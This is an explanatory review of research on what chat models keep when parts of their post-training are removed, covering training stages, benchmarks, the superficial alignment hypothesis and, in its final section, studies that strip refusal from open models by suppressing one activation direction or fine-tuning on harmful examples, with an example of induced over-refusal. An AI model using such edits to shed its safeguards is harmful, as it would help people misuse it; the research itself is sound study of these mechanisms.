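# What a Language Model Keeps When Its Post-Training Is Partly Removed

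## Pretraining, post-training and the assistant persona

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model trained in two stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Researchers can weaken or undo parts of post-training and then test what is left. Their experiments bear on whether a test of a model's knowledge would show that it had lost the behavior post-training gave it.

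A simple sum shows how a base model differs from a post-trained one. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, a base model continues the text "Q: What is 2+2? A:" with "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0." It then switches to Chinese and a new question about how fast one must move to catch up with light. The post-trained model answers "2 + 2 equals 4." and stops. Both get the sum right, but the base model treats the question as the opening of a document, and documents rarely end after one answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* gives a similar example, in which Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

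A post-trained model typically replies that it is an AI assistant when asked "Who are you?", whereas a base model has no fixed role and may reply as any character who fits the text. A post-trained model also usually refuses a request for help with a crime, while a base model tends to produce a plausible continuation of the text.

### The two training stages

The Olmo models are a good worked example because Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes their data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the recipe for models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the stored numbers that determine what a model computes.

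In pretraining, the model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, by lowering the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. To predict such text well, a model has to learn many facts.

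Two shorter steps complete the base model: "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and training on long documents. The midtraining material already includes instructions with answers and worked examples of reasoning, so the boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining runs of equal length with and without this material. Including it raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. An experiment that fully returned a recent chat model to its base model would therefore still leave a model trained on examples of an assistant's work.

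Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, trains on about 2.27 million prompts during SFT. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, starts from the Think model after SFT and goes through SFT again on another 2.15 million prompts.

Preference training comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 uses DPO, and many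 of its pairs were made without anyone judging the answers. The "better" answer comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the "worse" one from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion weights. The model learns from the contrast between them. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of Olmo 3 Think only to imitate the better answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they trained it to prefer those answers over the worse ones, the score rose to 72.9.

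The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a mathematical result matches the reference answer or code passes its tests. Olmo 3 also includes general chat, where a language model judges the responses.

Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days, roughly 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. Proportions like these make the superficial alignment hypothesis seem plausible. It holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that post-training only selects how the model uses it. Olmo is convenient for testing such ideas because Ai2 has released a separate model for every stage of training, as listed in the *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* model card.

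### The chat template

A post-trained model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. A chat template turns a conversation into a single text, using fixed markers to show where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. Templates differ even between models trained from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of markers, while Zephyr-7B, which shares its base model, puts a marker for the speaker's role before the message. A model does much worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

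Some templates separate the parts of a model's output as well as the speakers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format with "channels", which keep the model's reasoning and its calls to outside tools apart from its answer to the user.

Because the template is part of the input, leaving it out of an experiment on post-training changes the model's behaviour even though the weights stay the same.

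### Weights, activations and directions

Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each input. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how they lead to an answer. The model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every token position. A state can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The next token comes from the final layer's state at the last position.

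Each internal state is a long list of numbers (2,880 of them in OpenAI's gpt-oss models), so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in this space that tracks some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. One common way to find it is to average the activations over many inputs with the property, average them again over inputs without it, and subtract:

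v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Here h is an internal state. The projection of a new state onto v then measures how strongly the property is present.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this method to the assistant character. They instructed three chat models to play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and put the same 240 questions to each role. They also collected answers from the models in their default state. They then subtracted the average activation over the fully played roles from the average default activation, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

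### Persona and knowledge as measurable things

The assistant persona is the default character of a post-trained model: how it describes itself, its tone and answer format, its helpfulness and its refusals. These traits are measured separately, and a model can lose one and keep the others. Refusal is usually measured as the share of harmful requests that the model declines. To test self-description, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, asked it questions such as "Who are you?" and had a second language model judge the replies. When they built their role vectors, they had a judge distinguish full role-play, in which the model never mentions being an AI, from partial role-play, in which it adopts some features of the role but still identifies as an AI.

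Position along the Assistant Axis gives a further, internal measure, with two complications. First, when Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, the main axes along which characters differ were nearly identical to the chat model's. Post-training therefore seems to select a region in a space of characters that pretraining had already formed. Second, the assistant direction varies by language within a model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.378 to 0.911.

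Part of the persona may come from the system prompt, an instruction that the template places before the conversation, rather than from the weights. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think 7B includes 290 prompts about the model's identity, about one in 7,800, but Ai2 also supplies the identity through a system prompt. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, a note on release settings, the public demo of the 7B Instruct model had the identity prompt and the downloadable version did not. Asking "Who are you?" is therefore a weak test of what post-training did to the weights unless the researcher controls the system prompt.

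Knowledge here means facts that a model can use to answer questions. Laubrock trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) to tell true statements from false ones, including negated statements. The probes did this almost perfectly in every model tested. Several base models still answered questions about the negated statements poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. A question-answering score can therefore rise even when the model represents no more than before.

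A model's refusal to answer can also be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. To keep its gpt-oss models from helping with biological weapons, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, which limits what the models know, and taught them in post-training to refuse, which changes how they behave. Someone who removes the refusals still has a model whose knowledge is limited by the filtering.

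### Four benchmarks and two ways of scoring

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and is the usual proxy for knowledge. GSM8K consists of school math word problems that each take several steps of arithmetic. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, so it measures one part of assistant behavior more than knowledge. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common misconception. It is the hardest to classify because a model may fail either by lacking the fact or by repeating what people often write.

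Scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct after each step of post-training, from Ettinger and colleagues, show how differently such tests can move:

| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam knowledge | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | recall of facts | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval | checkable instructions | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
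| AlpacaEval 2 | chat answers, as a model judges them | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The MMLU score stays within three points. The rating of chat answers rises by 27 points in one step and then falls by ten. The mathematics score rises by 19 points, which already fits poorly with the idea that post-training changes only a model's manner.

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. The first is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and count the most probable one as its answer. This works for a base model because the model doesn't have to write anything. The second is to let the model write a response and then search the text for its choice. For a multilingual version of MMLU, OpenAI stripped out the formatting and looked for translations of the word "Answer". Ettinger and colleagues let their post-trained models reason at length, then used a pattern-matching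 program to extract the answer.

Scores on written answers depend on format as well as knowledge. In one midtraining experiment, Ettinger and colleagues included the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. The resulting model scattered these tokens through its output, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The score fell to 0 mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers; the model had forgotten little of its arithmetic. Scoring by probabilities avoids this problem, but an edit that makes a model favour option A lowers its score without erasing a fact. Base and chat scores are also hard to compare across the two methods, because a gap of a few points may come from the method alone.

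### Removal and the logic of dissociation

Experimenters remove parts of post-training in four ways:

- Activation edits leave the weights alone and change the internal states while the model runs, for example by adding or subtracting a direction.
- Weight edits change the stored numbers directly, for example by scaling down the post-training update Δ, the weights of the post-trained model minus those of its base model.
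- Further training continues from the post-trained model on new examples, which may be harmless text or may aim to break its refusals.
- Unlearning is training meant to make the model lose one chosen fact, skill or behaviour and keep the rest.

The model's conduct usually changes a great deal, while its benchmark scores change little. Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for the stronger case, in which damage elsewhere has the opposite effect. The textbook example is a pair of patients, one who understands speech but can barely produce it and another who speaks fluently but understands little.

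A single dissociation, in which an edit removes one ability but spares another, is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks, because one ability may be more fragile. Suppose that refusal and exam knowledge depend on the same machinery, but refusal needs nearly all of it and exam knowledge needs only half. Moderate damage will then abolish refusal and leave MMLU scores intact. The way each ability is measured can also create a misleading dissociation. If the probability of the correct option falls from 90% to 40%, and the other three options have 20% each, the model still gets full marks for the question, whereas a refusal can flip on the choice of its first few words. Accuracy is similarly insensitive for small models, which perform at chance on many tests, so Ettinger and colleagues track the probability these models give to the correct answer, which changes long before accuracy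 does. Using the same measure after an edit would make the comparison fairer.

A double dissociation rules out the simplest version of the fragility account, in which persona and knowledge scores both depend on one quantity r, the amount of intact machinery. In that version, the scores are P = f(r) and K = g(r), and neither falls as r grows. If intervention 1 leaves the model with a lower P and a higher K than intervention 2, the lower P requires r₁ < r₂ and the higher K requires r₁ > r₂, which cannot both hold. The scores must therefore depend on at least two quantities, though these may overlap a good deal. Removing the persona can supply only half of the evidence for a double dissociation, and the rest has to come from experiments that erase knowledge and leave the assistant's conduct in place.

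## The superficial alignment hypothesis and how it can be measured

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a chat model of the same name from Meta. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, by which they meant post-training in general, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text contains forum answers, manuals, short stories and insults, and on this view post-training picks out the kind of text that a helpful assistant would write. They inferred, and could test, that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

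### LIMA's thousand examples

The researchers trained LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with responses, using no preference training or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared one style. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3 Think 7B uses more than 2 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning alone.

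For each of 300 test prompts, crowd workers saw one response from LIMA and one from another model, and either picked the better one or said that neither was significantly better. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the state of the art. The figure was 46% for Anthropic's Claude, 58% for Google's Bard and 65% for DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

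More data of the same kind did not help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed flat. But adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data raised its share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. LIMA learned refusals less completely than tone and format. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples refused a harmful request at least partly, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

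A critique on the web forum LessWrong, *MetaAI*, objected that the paper reported no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU or TruthfulQA. It also pointed out that the 43% combines wins and ties. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons with GPT-4, tied 25% and lost 57%. The critique estimated that if raters had been forced to pick a winner, LIMA would have won 29% and GPT-4 71%. The 80% on the 30 sensitive prompts can't be compared with other models' results because nobody ran those prompts on them.

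Some commenters defended the paper. One argued that human raters are generally a better guide than benchmarks, and another that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training was unlikely to raise. The second reply strengthens the objection, because if a thousand examples leave knowledge unchanged, LIMA's MMLU score should be close to LLaMA 65B's, and comparing the two would have directly tested the first half of the hypothesis. Preference ratings can't replace that comparison, because raters reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) had GPT-4o compare answers to GSM8K problems. It preferred a model trained on LIMA's examples to one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems, even though the LIMA-trained model got many of the answers wrong.

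### How far a prompt alone can go

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had a post-trained model answer a question by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how the base model ranked the post-trained model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

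For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, averaged over 1,000 examples. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words that structure an answer, such as "However" and "Here", or words that lead into a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all at unshifted positions. The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on.

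These percentages somewhat overstate how closely the base model matches the post-trained model, because the base model always continues a text that the post-trained model has begun. They also weight all tokens equally. In an answer to a harmful request, the opening word, such as "Sorry" or "Here", is only one position in a few hundred, but it determines most of what follows.

Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models act as assistants without further training. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and harmless assistant and then gives three sample questions with answers. One sample question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice. GPT-4 graded responses to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded responses to 200 harmful ones on the same scale. On the ordinary instructions,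 Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for the chat version. URIAL also raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 when the prompt had eight examples. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored higher with URIAL than their official post-trained versions did (4.63 against 4.44, and 4.74 against 4.67). The base models remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these may still need training.

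Later tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 judge grades a first reply and then the reply to a follow-up question, on a scale up to 10. Four of their nine pairs show the pattern:

| Model | First reply, base + URIAL | First reply, post-trained | Second reply, base + URIAL | Second reply, post-trained |
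|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first reply, URIAL did about as well as post-training only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. It fell behind with newer and stronger models, and far behind on the second reply, partly because its examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the post-trained version's 7.73.

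They also found that some of URIAL's success came from how the model picked its tokens. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first reply when it always took the most probable token and a penalty discouraged repetition. With URIAL, it scored 7.00. These settings strongly affected the quality of the base model's replies but hardly affected the post-trained model's. So one effect of post-training is to make the model reliably give good answers that the base model already ranks first.

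Another result supports the idea that the examples convey style. Zhao and colleagues paired each sample question with the answer to a different question from the same category, which made the content wrong but kept the style right. Mistral-7B v0.2 still scored 6.24. Its score dropped to 4.13 when the answers came from unrelated categories.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Discussions of the hypothesis tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The second is that bringing this knowledge out takes very little data, computation or prompting. The third is that a model whose post-training is removed loses only its manner of responding and keeps its knowledge.

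LIMA and URIAL test how little training text or prompting a pretrained model needs to answer like an assistant. They indirectly support the claim that the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, because LIMA's 750,000 tokens of training text and URIAL's 1,011-token prompt are too short to contain all the facts in the answers. Neither experiment removed anything from a post-trained model.

Removing even a very small post-training change can substantially lower a model's performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, and added to each weight matrix a correction built from the matrix's own main components and fixed random numbers. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to adjust only 13 multipliers, which the matrices shared and which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy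 on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Some of that gain probably reflects format, because the same model without the multipliers scores 88% in the paper's other evaluation set-up. But across six mathematics benchmarks, several of them much harder, the multipliers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1. Deleting them would lower that average by about ten points without removing any facts from the model.

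Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If so, a change of style can account for a sizeable part of a benchmark score. The result covers only mathematics, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems.

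Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* draws a related distinction between how little training is needed and how much it changes the model. The essay accepts that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, and compares it to Formula 1 teams, which gain more from tuning a car over a season than from moving to a new chassis. But it rejects the word "superficial" because a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. Ai2 raised the average score of one of its chat models from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining untouched.

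A second difference between economy and removal is the model each starts from. Let θ be the weights of the base model and θ + Δ those of the post-trained one. Economy means that some short recipe makes θ perform well. A removal experiment edits θ + Δ, and the edit seldom recovers θ. It may miss most of Δ, and it may also damage what the model learned in pretraining, since Δ changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The edited model can therefore do worse than the base model or almost as well as the post-trained one, so it has to be tested.

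A small amount of later training can make a model unable to use knowledge it still has from pretraining. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some by people and some by AI, to a model's fine-tuning data. The model then got better at telling AI-written from human text in newspapers and textbooks, but its judgments on chat messages were reversed. The information about authorship inside the model had hardly changed.

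Even the claim about where an ability comes from is hard to check from scores alone, because a model with a dormant ability and a model without it can score the same before training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point and proposes telling the two cases apart by how many bits of information training has to store in the weights.

### Task complexity

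Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, also measure in bits, but they measure the length of a program. They build their definition in steps, using school mathematics as the running example.

A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs and a scoring function S. In the example, inputs and outputs are texts, and p is a distribution over word problems. S(x, y) is 1 if y correctly answers problem x and 0 if it doesn't. For "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", the output "five" scores 1.

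The score of a program P is its expected result on inputs drawn from p:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

For school mathematics this is simply the share of problems that the program gets right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write T_δ for the task of reaching a score of at least δ. The complexity of the task at that level is the length of the shortest program that gets there:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

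The program must be self-contained. A program that solves 90% of school problems would have to include everything needed to read English, plan a solution, add and multiply, so C(T_90%) is presumably very large. Task complexity derives from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, but it covers a whole range of inputs and allows imperfect answers.

Now the program gets a language model for free. With P_θ for a program that can read the model's weights θ, the conditional complexity is

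C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The weights don't count towards the program's length. With a good model, the program for school mathematics may need little more than a few lines of code and a hint about how to answer. If C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, the model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task, meaning that b bits are enough to make it reach the score δ.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many tasks of practical interest that have a high C(T_δ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose cutoffs for b and δ, so they plot the whole trade-off between length and score.

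This wording links a program's length to the source of its knowledge. If no short program can solve school problems by itself, but a short program with access to θ can, the missing information must come from θ. They therefore define the information a model contains about a task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), a definition that does not involve removal.

### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

No procedure can compute C(T_δ | θ) in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. If a 5,000-bit program works, the true complexity is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore look for short working programs, written in Python. They treat all software libraries as part of the machine, so only the script and whatever else it has to load count toward the length. Earlier arguments for the hypothesis pointed to small datasets, small weight changes or clever prompts,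 and in this framework each of these is a way to write a program.

A program made of data contains training examples and trains the model on them before the model answers anything. It stores the examples in compressed form and uses the model itself to decompress them. A token to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a highly predictable token takes almost none. The better the model already predicts mathematical text, the shorter the program is.

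A program made of adapters stores the result of training. The usual adapter, LoRA, is a pair of small matrices whose product the program adds to one of the model's large weight matrices. Each trained number takes 16 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers to store and at what precision.

The third kind of program uses a prompt. The script decompresses the prompt, places it before each problem and runs the model with its weights unchanged. The prompt may contain only worked examples, or it may also explain the task, as in URIAL.

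The length includes the finished program but not the work of finding it. If an adapter takes hundreds of thousands of examples to train, only its stored numbers count toward the length. A small b therefore means that the adaptation contains little information, though finding it may have taken a lot of work.

### How short the programs are

The experiments use SmolLM3 3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, and the versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights. For the pretrained models, Vergara-Browne and colleagues took checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining adds instructions and worked solutions, so these checkpoints have had less exposure to such data than an ordinary base model.

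On GSM8K, the unadapted models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The script for a prompt-based program takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was prompt-based, as most of the shortest ones were, its compressed prompt takes up only about 650 bits. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. By comparison, Olmo3-7B's pretraining data is 23.7 terabytes.

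It is hard to say how much of the jump to 72.2% comes from arithmetic the model could always do. A base model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it keeps writing after the answer or states it in an unexpected form, and a short prompt fixes that. Either way, the same weights score more than 40 points lower without the 545 bytes, which illustrates why a gain that takes little information to produce need not survive when that information is removed.

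The best method depended on the program length allowed. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training on a few examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo3-7B reached 1.1% on GSM8K, and after pretraining the best reached 67.6%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the ability comes from pretraining, because the methods and task data were the same in both cases. The gap was smaller on IFEval, 26.6% against 68.5%, presumably because a model can follow some instructions, such as avoiding commas, without understanding much.

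Reaching a pretrained model's best score could take programs far longer than those in the headline figures. Olmo3-7B needed 5 × 10⁶ bits on GSM8K, roughly 600 kilobytes, and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits on IFEval. SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K up to 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program could contain a complete new set of weights, and an adaptation that large is hard to call superficial.

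After post-training, the models came close to their best scores with little more than the bare script, and lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with a short program.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The search couldn't reach these higher scores from the pretrained checkpoint, even with programs gigabytes in size. Either it missed a better program, or the later stages taught the model something new. We can't tell which from this comparison, partly because the later stages include midtraining. The post-training data of both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain some of the gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge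 this, so they drew the same curves for translation and for e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### Replies to critics, and limits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used their measure to revisit three earlier arguments. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that scores keep rising as fine-tuning examples accumulate, and took this as evidence against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition fixes a target score δ, and that reaching a high target may take a lot of information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image file, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. They thus defend the hypothesis for good scores but leave it open for the best ones, which concedes a fair part of the criticism.

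Other researchers compressed the post-training update Δ to about one bit per weight and took the result as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that is still 3 × 10⁹ bits. The largest dataset in the experiments, the one for GSM8K, takes only 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the training is a hundred times shorter than the compressed update. The size of Δ, even compressed, is therefore a poor measure of how much information went into it.

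The remaining critics had counted as superficial only what a model can do after retraining its output layer, and had found that mathematics needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the procedure and found that the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to changes in one layer. However, under their definition a change can count as superficial regardless of where in the network it happens and how many other abilities come to depend on it, and those are the things that matter for removal experiments.

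The measured lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist. Nobody has measured C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so the premise that these tasks are hard in themselves is supported only by its plausibility and by the failure of the random-weight models.

The measure could still be useful in removal experiments. After an edit lowers a model's score, researchers could look for the shortest program that restores it. If a few hundred bytes of prompt are enough, the edit blocked access to an ability that is still there. If the shortest program takes megabytes, the edit probably destroyed something. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a related use for models with public weights. They argue that if access to the weights hardly shortens the program for a dangerous task, releasing them does not make that task much easier.

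## Interventions on internal activations: refusal and the assistant character

Editing activations is the most selective way to remove part of post-training, because it targets one trait, such as refusal, and leaves the rest of the update alone. If the assistant persona can be removed without damaging knowledge, this method should separate the two most cleanly.

### Refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that suppressing one direction in the activations largely removed refusal in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In Llama-3 8B, the share of harmful requests that received a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Strengthening the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga,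 saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues then ran the edited models through standard benchmarks. For the largest model in each family, the scores before and after the edit were:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
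| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

The changes on MMLU and GSM8K are small, and some scores rose. Llama-3 70B lost 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K, while Llama-2 70B gained 1.5 on GSM8K. Across all 13 models, the average MMLU score fell by about half a point. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, more than chance would explain. The other three Qwen models lost at most one point on GSM8K, so the damage probably came from that particular edit rather than from a general link between refusal and arithmetic.

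TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the table and by as much as 5.9 in the smaller Yi 6B. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions involve misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, topics on which one would expect models with and without safety training to answer differently. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. Llama-3 8B disputed the premise. The edited version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, but instead of using this to correct the user, it suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth.

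In each of the five families, the drop in TruthfulQA score shrinks as the models get larger. Among the Qwen models, it falls from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion weights to 1.4 at 72 billion. Larger models may have other ways of resisting a false premise that the edit leaves intact. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B replied that there is none and gave evidence that the Earth is round.

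Arditi and colleagues used each model's chat template in the refusal tests but not in the benchmarks, because they followed the practice of a public leaderboard. The benchmark scores in the table therefore show that the edit preserved the models' abilities on plain text, but not whether the assistant still answers exam questions as well in a conversation.

Arditi and colleagues partly filled this gap with a finer measure, the average loss (the same −log p that pretraining minimises). They computed it on web text and on answers that each unedited model had written to ordinary instructions. On web text, the loss rose in some models and fell in others, never by more than 0.03. On the models' own answers, it rose in all 13 models, by 0.003 to 0.068. Some rise is expected, because almost any change to a model makes it worse at predicting text the original wrote. In Llama-3 8B, the edit raised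 this loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while fine-tuning on harmful examples, which removed refusal about as thoroughly, raised it to 0.273.

Arditi and colleagues also report that the model's chat personality seemed unchanged. The edited Llama-3 8B answered harmless instructions much as before, often word for word. It could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the edit had not just blocked certain phrases. They call these experiments preliminary, and the evidence is thin because it consists of sample answers from a single model, with no score for tone or self-description.

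Refusal also did not always disappear. Llama-2 7B comes with a system prompt that asks for safe and ethical answers. The edited model complied with 22.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, when given this prompt, and with 79.9% without it. The same prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen 7B, which complied with about three quarters of the requests either way. Llama-2 seems to have still refused some requests because it could follow an instruction to be safe, even though its trained tendency to refuse was mostly gone.

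### The same check on newer models

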